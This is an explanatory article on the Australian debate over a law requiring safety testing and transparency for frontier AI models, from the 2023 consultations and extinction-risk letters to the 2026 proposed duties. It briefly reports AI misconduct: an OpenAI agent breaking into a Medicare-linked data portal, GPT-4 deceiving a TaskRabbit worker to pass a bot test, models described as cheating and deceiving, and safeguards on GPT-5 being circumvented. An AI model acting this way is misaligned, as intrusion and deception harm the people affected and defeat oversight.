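# Calls for an Australian law on safety testing and transparency for frontier AI models

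## Frontier AI and Australian AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, some Australian researchers, campaigners and members of parliament have called for a national law on the most capable AI models. They want companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release and report the results to a regulator or the public. They often cite warnings that AI could cause human extinction. For most of this period the Australian government preferred existing laws and voluntary measures, but in July 2026 it promised binding national standards for AI. In November it proposed safety duties for AI companies and a regulator to enforce them, after an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks largely on its own) broke into a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. As of December 2026, the duties have only been announced, and no Act is in force.

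### Terms

A model is the trained mathematical core of an AI product. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources used ChatGPT as an example of an AI system and GPT-4, which ran inside it, as an example of a model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. This makes it difficult to draft a statute, which needs a threshold that stays stable long enough to enforce. Lawmakers can base that threshold on the computation used in training, the model's capabilities, or the size of the company.

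A *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models, for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An Australian bank that offers its customers a chatbot running on one of these models is a *deployer*. Much of the Australian debate is about whether new duties should fall on developers or deployers.

*Pre-deployment testing* means looking for dangerous abilities and behaviour before a model's release. For example, a tester might spend a week trying to get a new model to break into a computer network. *Independent evaluation* is testing by somebody other than the developer, with access that the developer gives voluntarily or is required to give. An example would be the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body announced in November 2025, obtaining a model from a developer and running its own tests. A *transparency duty* is a legal duty to publish specified information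 or give it to a regulator. The department proposed such a duty in 2024, which would have required any organisation training a very large model with potentially dangerous abilities to tell the Australian Government about the training run.

A government can encourage safety testing and transparency through a voluntary standard or require them by law. Australia has had a Voluntary AI Safety Standard since 2024, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. A duty in an Act binds everyone the Act covers, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach, but nobody has to ask permission before going ahead. A small example is a duty that begins on 10 December 2026, when organisations under the Privacy Act must start stating in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect a person (Neely, *Australia is getting AI obligations,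 not an AI law*, 2026).

A licence is stronger still, because the activity is unlawful until a regulator permits it. A company with only a duty to test could find something alarming, record it properly, release the model anyway and still comply. Under a licence, it would need the regulator's consent to release the model.

### The first consultation, June 2023 to January 2024

The Australian Government began with a discussion paper that asked whether Australia had the right arrangements for the safe and responsible use and development of AI. It took submissions from 1 June to 4 August 2023 and responded on 17 January 2024 in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024).

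Almost all submitters wanted the government to act on harms from AI, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups mostly wanted the government to amend existing laws or issue guidance on them, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to ask for new laws, or for a dedicated AI Act like those the European Union, Canada and Korea were then pursuing. Many submitters wanted preventive rules for frontier models in particular, where harm could be hard or impossible to reverse. Their proposals included internal and external testing before release, and licensing for high-risk AI development.

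The government accepted much of this assessment. It concluded that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur" and committed to considering mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings. It was more tentative about frontier and general-purpose models, recognising a "need to consider specific obligations" and noting that Australian applications can contain models from overseas. Meanwhile, it began developing a voluntary standard and options for labelling AI-generated material, and began setting up an expert group to advise on possible binding rules.

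### The mandatory guardrails paper of September 2024

The department published its proposals in September 2024, together with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, and took comments for four weeks, until 4 October. The proposals remain the most detailed scheme of binding AI rules the government has put out, but it never enacted them.

Most of the scheme depended on whether a *use* of AI was high-risk. An organisation would have had to weigh the risk of harm to:

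- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law

It would then have considered how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, because it affects access to work and may discriminate. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not, and neither would unlocking a phone by face, though other facial recognition might. The department also invited views on replacing these principles with a fixed list of high-risk uses, as in the EU and in Canada's bill, and on banning some uses. It proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

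The department defined general-purpose models as those that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. A test of foreseeable use fits such models badly, because nobody can list in advance what people will do with them. The department warned that by the time a harm is foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it, so it proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model.

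That is very broad and, read literally, would cover a small free model that runs on a laptop. The department may have seen this problem, since elsewhere in the same paper it limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, and it asked respondents whether a threshold would work better. The options included training computation of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and the advice of a scientific panel. The EU had already settled on two tiers, with some rules for all general-purpose models and more for those that pose "systemic risk".

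The department also briefly discussed loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It wrote that the severity and likelihood were unclear and that research was limited. However, it listed the potential for catastrophic harm, "such as via weaponisation", among its reasons for preferring to prevent harm rather than rely on lawsuits afterwards.

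Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and of general-purpose models, would have had to meet ten requirements.

| Guardrail | What the organisation would have had to do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up and publish an accountability process, with policies, clear roles and staff training | Accountability |
| 2 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Risk management |
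| 3 | Secure the system, check the quality and legality of its data, and disclose data sources | Data and security |
| 4 | Test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards | Testing |
| 5 | Make sure people can understand the system, oversee it and step in | Human oversight |
| 6 | Tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and, by best efforts, when AI produced the content | Transparency to users |
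| 7 | Give people whom the system harms a way to complain and contest the outcome | Redress |
| 8 | Share information about data, limitations and risks with other companies in the supply chain | Transparency to companies |
| 9 | Keep technical records, and give them to authorities on request | Transparency to government |
| 10 | Complete a conformity assessment before release, and repeat it periodically | Checking compliance |

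Guardrail 4 mainly covered testing. Each organisation would have chosen methods to suit the use. A maker of facial recognition software, for instance, would have measured accuracy across social groups. Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to do adversarial testing for "emergent or potentially dangerous capabilities", which is close to what campaigners mean by safety testing. Guardrail 10 would have required certification that the organisation had met all the guardrails. A government body, a third party or the developer itself could have provided this, so the 2024 scheme allowed independent evaluation but did not guarantee it.

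The transparency rules, guardrails 6, 8 and 9, also had a gap, because no guardrail required developers to publish their test results. Guardrail 9 required records of test methods and results, which authorities could demand, and guardrail 8 required developers to explain a system's limits and risks to deployers. Deployers were to report adverse incidents to developers, but there was no general duty to notify the government. Guardrail 9 also contained the duty to disclose large training runs, which was the paper's rule most directly aimed at frontier developers.

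### Three ways to legislate

The department left open how to turn the guardrails into law, and offered three options.

Option 1 was to write the guardrails into existing laws, sector by sector. Businesses and regulators know those laws, and the government could learn as it went. But the department expected slow progress and inconsistent definitions. Rules could apply before release only in sectors where the law already allows this, such as medicines and medical devices.

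Option 2 was a framework Act containing a single set of definitions and guardrails. These would take effect only when Parliament amended another Act to refer to them, and the existing regulator for that field would then enforce them with its existing penalties. This would make definitions consistent but leave the gaps between regulators.

Option 3 was a new AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent AI regulator, which could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Where a sector's law already offered similar protection, that law would take precedence. The department saw full coverage and consistent enforcement as advantages. The disadvantages were possible duplication and the time and money needed to find or set up a regulator.

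The choice of option probably mattered more for frontier developers than the wording of any guardrail. The department warned that option 2 might not reach model developers, because many existing Australian laws place their obligations on the businesses that use AI models. Option 1 has the same limit. Only a standalone Act would clearly have put duties on a company like OpenAI for how it builds and tests a model.

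### The National AI Plan and the July 2026 speech

The government dropped the idea of a dedicated AI Act in 2025, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The National AI Plan of December 2025 confirmed that decision. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarises the plan's approach as voluntary guidance plus targeted amendments to existing laws. The new AI Safety Institute (AISI) would monitor and test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, leaving enforcement to existing regulators.

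Seven months later, the government changed course again. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised in a speech at the University of Sydney a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027, after seeking agreement from the state and territory leaders (*AI in Australia's interests*, 2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the university who co-directs its Centre for AI, Trust, and Governance, told Information Age that the shift was no surprise because aspiration and voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

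The most detailed parts of the promise concerned large data centres, and little of it concerned testing models. Data centre owners would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and keep water use down. Albanese also promised that no company could train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including over the price. He referred to the frontier once in the speech, when he spoke of the "frontier AI investment" he hoped to attract. *AI in Australia's interests*, a media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton from the same day, listed safety after energy and water among its compliance requirements.

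Albanese's reasoning helps explain the emphasis. He argues that AI needs land, power and computing capacity, and that Australia has plenty to offer, so it can set terms before companies build. This gives the government much more leverage over a company that wants a data centre in New South Wales than over one that trains its models in the United States and sells access to Australians online.

In the speech, Albanese also created the Office of AI, which began work the same day inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It leads the design of the standards and coordinates work previously spread across ministries, including on copyright, energy, schools and national security. Albanese gave it no role in testing models, which is the AISI's job, or in penalising companies.

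### The position in December 2026

Safety rules for frontier models became part of the plan in September, before the November announcement. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran a consultation on the standards from 18 September to 9 October, and its *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* invited comments on energy, water, skills and the location of projects. According to Neely, the consultation paper covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and also set out safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting. The journalist cmwlsn, in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (2026), was "pleasantly surprised", because experts had long pressed for such arrangements and the government had barely raised them.

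On 10 November Albanese announced wider duties, including independent evaluation and rapid notification of incidents, and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the duties would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. That appears to include companies that don't train models there. According to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, the duties are to form part of the Australian Standards for AI legislation, so they share its timetable.

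The government still only intended to introduce that legislation on 25 November, Neely wrote. By then it had released draft bills on privacy and on a digital duty of care, but neither was the bill for the frontier duties. The digital duty of care would require AI companies to design their services for safety and address potential harms in advance. The government still plans to legislate the standards in early 2027, but when it announced the duties it had set no date for introducing them, EconoTimes reported in *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

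## The 2023 warnings and what they asked of governments

Much of the Australian argument about extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, draws on three short texts from 2023: an American open letter in March, a one-sentence statement in May, and an Australian letter to the industry minister in July. They called for quite different things, though they are easy to confuse.

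### The March letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

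The institute claimed that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, not even their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs, then asked whether humanity should build nonhuman minds that might replace us and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter.

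Its main request was that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if companies would not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". For the longer term the institute wanted:

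- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools, to identify synthetic content and trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

That list already includes much of what was later debated in Australia, such as a regulator and independent checks. But the institute did not say which governments should do what, what the auditors should test for, or who would see the results. It also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", though in the FAQs it suggested training computation as a proxy, the measure the Australian department raised as an option in its 2024 guardrails paper.

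The letter's safety standard is also much stricter than a duty to test and report, because the system itself would have to be safe.

InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4* listed 16 signatories from Australian universities and government agencies. They included Kimberlee Weatherall, the Sydney law professor who would later say that voluntary standards weren't doing much, and the philosopher Seth Lazar of the Australian National University (ANU). Three were professors in computing fields, Richard Dazeley of Deakin, Peter Vamplew of Federation University and Peter Christen of ANU. Others included Andrew Robinson, who ran a centre for biosecurity risk analysis, Michael Gillings, who studied molecular evolution, and the mathematician Andrew Francis. Information Age's *Experts demand time out in AI race* adds Robert Brooks of the University of New South Wales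 (UNSW) and Joachim Diederich of the University of Queensland.

A signature on the letter is weak evidence that someone backed every item in it. The institute acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter, and that pranksters had added some false names before the institute tightened its checks.

### The May statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its statement on 30 May, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the centre explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to make that easier and to show how many experts shared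 the concern.

The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent researchers in the field. Signatories who worked in Australia included:

- Simon Goldstein, Australian Catholic University
- Peter Christen, ANU, who had also signed the March letter
- Terrence Mernagh, ANU, who had also signed the March letter
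- Manuel Graeber, University of Sydney
- Mary-Anne Williams, UNSW
- Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient Institute

The statement gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't explain how it would come about, and proposes no policy. "From AI" could mean a system that escapes control or a person who uses AI to build a weapon. Signatories could therefore disagree about almost everything a legislator would need to know.

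Some supporters of the statement had policies in mind, though supporting it did not commit anyone to them. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called for guardrails, new institutions and global action in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and compared the effort needed with that put into nuclear risk. He also told the ABC that the threat would need "global coordination", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the US Congress earlier that month for an AI agency and mandatory licensing.

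### The July letter

Good Ancestors Policy organised the Australian letter and used it to launch a campaign, Australians for AI Safety. In its submission to a New South Wales inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), it describes itself as a charity dedicated to reducing existential risk, roughly meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. The letter was addressed to Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, who was consulting on AI rules. It was out by 21 July, when the radio program The Wire broadcast Mulheron's (2023) item on the dispute.

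*Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post announcing the letter, summarises its requests. Husic should:

- recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI
- address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside known ones
- work with other countries on international governance
- support research into AI safety

None of the four requests would bind a company, since they include no duty to test or publish and no regulator. Australians for AI Safety's media release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, describes the signatories as a cross-section of Australian AI expertise and quotes one of them, Dazeley, who went further than the requests. "Our regulation needs to require transparency," Dazeley said, adding that it was neither safe nor ethical to release ever more advanced AI before people had the tools to analyse and monitor it. The campaign also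 pointed out that Singapore and the European Union had set up bodies to develop or run technical tests, while Australia had not proposed a national lab of this kind. Such a lab would give the government the skill to test a model but not the right to obtain one.

The campaign probably kept its requests modest because of where it thought the minister stood. In *Safe and Responsible AI*, its own submission to the consultation, the charity Good Ancestors Policy worried that the government might be disregarding existential and catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit, and asked it to acknowledge them. The charity also ran workshops to help people write submissions. About 50 people had attended by the time of the letter, and around 70% of them said they would have been unlikely to make a submission otherwise. Some of the submissions on frontier risk therefore came out of an organised effort,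 which is normal in a consultation but is a reason not to treat the submissions as a poll.

### From "extinction is possible" to "Australia should legislate"

The argument from the warnings to a national testing law needs quite a few steps, which campaigners and journalists sometimes skip. This section sets out one version of those steps and notes where each can be found in the 2023 texts.

1. AI could cause human extinction, and the chance is too large to ignore. *Asserted in the May statement. The March letter has a weaker claim, about losing control of civilisation.*
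2. Governments should give such a risk high priority even though it is uncertain. *In the May statement and the July requests.*
3. The danger comes largely from frontier models, so reducing it means changing how companies build and release them. *In the March letter.*
4. Competition keeps companies from taking enough care voluntarily. *In the March letter.*
5. Tests before release can reveal dangerous abilities or behaviour in time. *Missing.*
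6. If a test goes badly and the developer has to disclose it, somebody will change or stop the release. *Missing. The March letter has a stricter rule instead.*
7. An Australian law would change what developers do, even when they train their models overseas. *Missing.*
8. Australia should legislate now and not wait for an international agreement. *Missing.*

Conclusion: Australia should require safety testing and transparency by law.

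Premises 1 and 2 get most of the public attention, but they do little to settle which law to pass. Sacha Molitorisz, a law lecturer at the University of Technology Sydney, started from the May statement in a piece for UTS (2023) and called for digital services to bear responsibility for the harm they cause, along with a few broad legal principles, such as a requirement of fairness and a ban on coercion. Someone else could accept both premises and want a moratorium.

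Premise 5, that tests can find the danger in time, is hard to reconcile with the March letter. If, as the letter says, nobody can understand or predict these models, testers can't either, and a clean result would be only mildly reassuring. A bad result would still be useful, because one clear demonstration of a dangerous ability may justify holding a model back. Goldstein came closest to supplying this premise. He told Information Age (2023) that regulation should focus on monitoring AI for "dangerous capabilities", and listed hacking computers, deceiving users, changing people's beliefs and making complex plans. Testers can look for these without first agreeing on whether AI will kill everyone.

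If anything, the 2023 texts count against premises 7 and 8. Hendrycks wanted global action, and the July campaign asked Husic to work on international governance. Neither explained what one country's law could do about models that companies train elsewhere. That omission is understandable, because the warnings were meant to get governments to take the risk seriously, and nobody had asked for a draft Australian bill. But anyone who cites them in support of such a bill needs other support for the last four premises. They may not need premise 1 if a smaller harm, such as AI-run hacking, is serious enough to justify the same law.

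### The objection that the warnings were hype

Tim Miller, then co-director of the University of Melbourne's Centre of AI and Digital Ethics, told Information Age that it was "ridiculous" to put AI on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, because those things either are happening or could happen tomorrow. Miller wrote on Twitter that the most powerful AI people knew how to build predicted sequences of words. Miller considered it "speculative" that a superintelligent agent would form its own goals, gain control of physical resources and decide to destroy humanity. Miller also suspected a commercial motive, because more people will think a company's product is worth buying and investing in if its leaders say it might outsmart everyone.

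Goldstein replied that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that AI was "completely unregulated", whereas nobody would let private companies develop nuclear weapons or super viruses for profit without government oversight. This is a decent argument for oversight if AI is dangerous, but it doesn't address Miller's doubt about whether it is.

The Future of Life Institute had addressed that doubt more directly in its March FAQs. It conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It also gave examples that did not depend on superintelligence. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model meant to design medicines could propose new biochemical weapons. OpenAI had also documented how GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test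 meant to keep bots out.

Miller's point that AI only predicts words is no longer a good reason to dismiss the possibility of extinction. In July 2026 the assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", as Weatherall (2026) reported in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*. That doesn't establish that extinction is likely. The suspicion about motives has some force against the company heads who signed in May, although a company can exaggerate a risk that is real. It has much less force against Hinton, who left Google to speak about the danger, or against a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University.

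### The objection that they were a distraction

Miller also complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, mostly to poorer people and people of colour. Information Age gave the example of Robodebt, an illegal government program that used a simple algorithm to pursue welfare recipients for debts. The harm came from people taking human judgement out of the decisions, not from a rogue computer.

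Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, developed this into an argument against premise 2. They accepted that AI progress might have raised the probability of a rogue system wiping out humanity. But they thought most signatories believed such a system would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, more urgent risks should come first, including inequality and the loss of freedom under powerful governments and companies. A "rogue human" with AI's help would probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also objected that the industry leaders who signed were asking for rules that could entrench their own power.

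They also asked why the companies didn't shut down their data centres if the signatories believed that current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone.

Lazar had signed the March letter two months earlier. This is consistent with Lazar's later position, because the March letter covered propaganda, jobs and the power of "unelected tech leaders", while the May statement singled out extinction and was signed by several of those leaders. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and be ready for new ones. They did not oppose preparing for extreme risks, and they explicitly endorsed the precautionary principle, the idea of acting against serious harm before proof is complete.

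The signatories' side had answers to most of these objections. Hendrycks said in the press release that governments should address the threat to human existence while they dealt with misuse and misinformation. The Future of Life Institute called present harms "deeply concerning", said the two concerns were not mutually exclusive, and listed its own work on discrimination and misleading AI claims. Its FAQs, written before anyone made the shutdown challenge, also contain a reply to it. They say that the labs might like a pause but feel pressure to continue because their competitors would. This pressure, described in premise 4, is a reason for a rule that binds all the labs.

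Two of Miller's colleagues at Melbourne, Coghlan and Cohney, suggested in *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* (2023) learning from both the "alignment" camp, which worried about AI that pursues goals contrary to human interests, and the "ethics" camp, which worried about bias and misinformation. The dispute continued in 2025, when Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* again argued for dealing with more urgent harms first, given limited research resources.

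There is little sign of the distraction in Australian government policy. The 42-page discussion paper of June 2023 did not mention existential risk, according to a Melbourne forum attendee quoted by the July campaign. The mandatory guardrails of 2024 were mostly about high-risk uses, and nothing suggests that the government dropped them because it was preoccupied with extinction risk. Extinction risk may well have taken up more newspaper space and researchers' time, however.

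### Husic's response

On 1 June 2023, the day the government released that discussion paper, the television presenter David Koch read the May statement to Husic and asked what regulation was needed. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Husic talked about the public's concern that technology was "getting ahead of itself" and about making sure existing laws were fit for purpose. When Koch asked about the risk itself, Husic brought up Robodebt and did not mention extinction.

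Later that month, on *Politics with Michelle Grattan*, Husic cited an estimate that AI could add up to $4 trillion to the economy by the early 2030s, and was particularly enthusiastic about AI's use in health. But he called misinformation "a genuine concern" and said deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, might provoke a government into a wrong decision.

The July campaign complained that Husic kept ignoring catastrophic and existential harms and dismissed them as "darkly negative". The media release does not state when he used that phrase, and the phrase does not appear in either June interview. In those interviews he passed over extinction without dismissing it, so the complaint that he ignored such harms is fairer than the complaint that he dismissed them.

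Greg Sadler, the campaign's spokesperson, replied that the signatories weren't being alarmist and wanted a measured approach in which AI safety was "part of the mix". He noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had said on 12 June that the world must take the warnings seriously. Guterres's statement shows that the concern had reached respectable institutions, but it is not much independent evidence of the risk, because he was relaying what AI developers and scientists had said. Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, said she did not know whether AI was an existential risk, but thought it worth having "common-sense mitigations just in case".

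Husic's position had moved by November, when he signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international agreement on AI safety, for Australia at a summit in Britain. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Lane noted that the agreement recognised a potential for serious, even catastrophic harm. Husic still doubted that "the worry is that the robots will take over", but thought AI-generated misinformation might take over. He also said that voluntary commitments would not be enough, that governments broadly agreed on the need for much more safety testing and auditing, and that companies could not be left to assess themselves.

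So the minister had more or less accepted the case for testing but remained unpersuaded about extinction. The government's public emphasis didn't change for some time. In January 2024, InDaily Queensland's *Government plans for 'disinformation deluge' when artificial intelligence hits stride* (2024) reported that the government was worried about disinformation, not an AI takeover. The campaign's requests became more concrete that year, when more than 40 experts called for an Australian AI Safety Institute in a joint submission to an inquiry, according to Australians for AI Safety (2024).

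## The case for an Australian law on frontier models now

The organisers of the July 2023 letter have since built a fuller case for legislation, which relies much less on the risk of extinction. It starts with who can reduce a risk. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Greg Sadler, who runs the charity Good Ancestors and speaks for its campaign, argued that some AI risks come from "black boxes" that Australian businesses can do little about. Sadler said that making those businesses responsible was like telling Australians to "install their own airbags and crumple zones".

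Sadler accepts that existing regulators can handle particular uses, such as AI in medical devices or aircraft. But nobody is responsible for a general-purpose model that might help one customer write a letter and another attack a hospital. The campaign doesn't trust voluntary safeguards to fill that gap. OpenAI warned that GPT-5 might help novices create known biological or chemical threats and added protections, but Britain's AI Security Institute found several ways around them. According to Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on cyber security, no regulation required anyone to check a model for dangerous knowledge or stopped a company from releasing a model that had it.

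The argument for acting early is that some mistakes can't be undone. Experts wrote in the 2024 joint submission that "too often, lessons are learned only after something goes wrong," and they thought this was too risky with AI systems that might match or surpass people.

This is a good argument for putting the duty on developers. A bank can't remove knowledge of nerve agents from a model it rents. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its trained parameters and nobody can recall it. But an Australian law might not fill the gap, since the developers are mostly overseas. On that point Good Ancestors, in *Mandatory Guardrails*, mainly urges Australia to be "courageous" and make its domestic rules shape global behaviour.

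### How the request hardened

In 2024 the experts asked only for a safety institute, in a submission to a Senate committee on adopting AI. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* reports some of the testimony that followed. Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, warned that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety" and said an institute would help create an export industry. His company tests frontier models, so it would probably benefit from an institute. Microsoft's Lee Hickin also saw value in one. The idea was easy to support because Australia had already committed to "create or expand" such bodies at a summit in Seoul that May.

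The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) recommended in November "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses of AI, following option 3 of the guardrails paper. The committee wanted the Act to define high-risk uses by principles, with an open-ended list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models. This is slightly odd drafting, since a model is not a use, but it would have brought companies like OpenAI under the Act. The committee had a Labor chair and a Greens deputy chair, so the idea did not come only from the government's critics.

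By March 2025 the campaign was asking for both an institute and an AI Act, in an open letter published before the federal election. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Paul Salmon, a human factors professor, called both "urgently required". The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who also signed, stressed the institute and the influence it would give Australia abroad. On 14 May the campaign sent the letter to the new industry minister, Tim Ayres. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) describes the signatories as hundreds of experts, public figures and concerned citizens. Because anyone could sign, the total doesn't show how many experts supported the letter.

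The government then dropped the idea of a standalone Act. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, condemned the decision. Its chair, John Pane, compared the new approach with the "light touch" privacy principles of 2000, calling them "an abject failure".

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026), a psychologist at the University of Queensland, called for mandatory safety testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In April, Good Ancestors called for mandatory transparency from frontier developers in *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), but thought incident reporting could begin as a small voluntary scheme inside an existing agency.

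Some advocates of safer AI did not ask for a frontier law. In May the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, brought experts together at Parliament House with Ayres, Charlton and the deputy prime minister. The foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026) lists seven priorities, including privacy reform, a better-resourced safety institute and the ability to test models before deployment. None is an Act for frontier developers, although participants wanted the institute to have "enforcement capability".

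The Medicare breach gave the campaign an Australian example. In September, The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026) reported new calls for urgent action.

### What the law would require

Supporters of a law have not agreed on a bill. Two proposals contain enough detail to compare, and they differ a lot. One comes from Good Ancestors' submissions of 2025 and 2026. The other is Hunter Jay's personal submission to the 2024 guardrails consultation, published as *A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia*.

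| | Good Ancestors | Jay |
|---|---|---|
| Who the law covers | Leading labs and new models, with stricter standards for open-weight models; deployers would also have to follow recognised standards | Only frontier models, for example those that cost more than about US$100 million to train |
| What testers look for | Ability to carry out cyberattacks, deceive people and operate autonomously | Dangerous capabilities, and whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended |
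| When they test | During development and before release | At several points during training, with access for third parties |
| What developers disclose | A safety framework, a scorecard for each model, and incidents | Large training runs, wherever in the world they happen |
| Who receives it | The public; incident reports go to government | Jay doesn't specify, but an independent body would assess each model |
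| What happens if a developer falls short | A regulator or minister can require compliance with standards; Good Ancestors names no fine | No licence to train or release the model |

A safety framework is a company's plan for managing dangerous abilities, and a scorecard sets out one model's capabilities, limits and test results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish frameworks voluntarily, so this part of the law might change little for them at first. Good Ancestors replies that independent reviewers rate voluntary frameworks across the industry as inadequate, that testing methods vary and that companies often don't publish results. A legal duty to publish would at least stop a company from quietly ending disclosure when it became inconvenient.

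The missing penalty is a bigger weakness, but Good Ancestors' proposal would put pressure on developers in another way. They could lose customers in critical infrastructure such as energy and water, which might matter even to a company that ignored an Australian fine. The government was considering a power to restrict risky vendors in those sectors, and Good Ancestors wanted ministers and operators to treat poor disclosure as a reason to avoid a vendor. It argued that a developer was "almost certainly" an unacceptable risk there if it had not made a detailed account of its model available to the AISI and other outside evaluators.

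Outside experts have given some support to these measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts and found that between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would effectively reduce it. Between 70% and 91% said the same of sharing information about incidents and security threats. Almost all the experts (98%) thought the audits were technically feasible. The survey was not about Australia, so it offers little evidence on whether the Australian government could get a developer to allow an audit.

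### A broad Act or a frontier Act

Jay's law would cover fewer companies than the Senate committee's but regulate them more strictly. A developer covered by the law would need a licence before training, during training and at deployment, and would have to be able to shut the model down. Everyone else would face few or no restrictions. Jay wanted a separate Act for frontier models and preferred to handle other AI through option 2, the framework Act.

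Jay thinks "nearly all of the risk" comes from future AI much more capable than people. Jay would therefore concentrate the law on cyberattacks, engineered diseases and conflict between people and superhuman systems, which become more likely as AI improves. Problems such as misidentified faces come from AI being incompetent and should shrink as it improves. Jay also worries that regulation could delay access to new models. By Jay's account, Anthropic kept its chatbot Claude out of the EU for over a year because of the regulatory burden, and even a model six months out of date can put its users at a real disadvantage.

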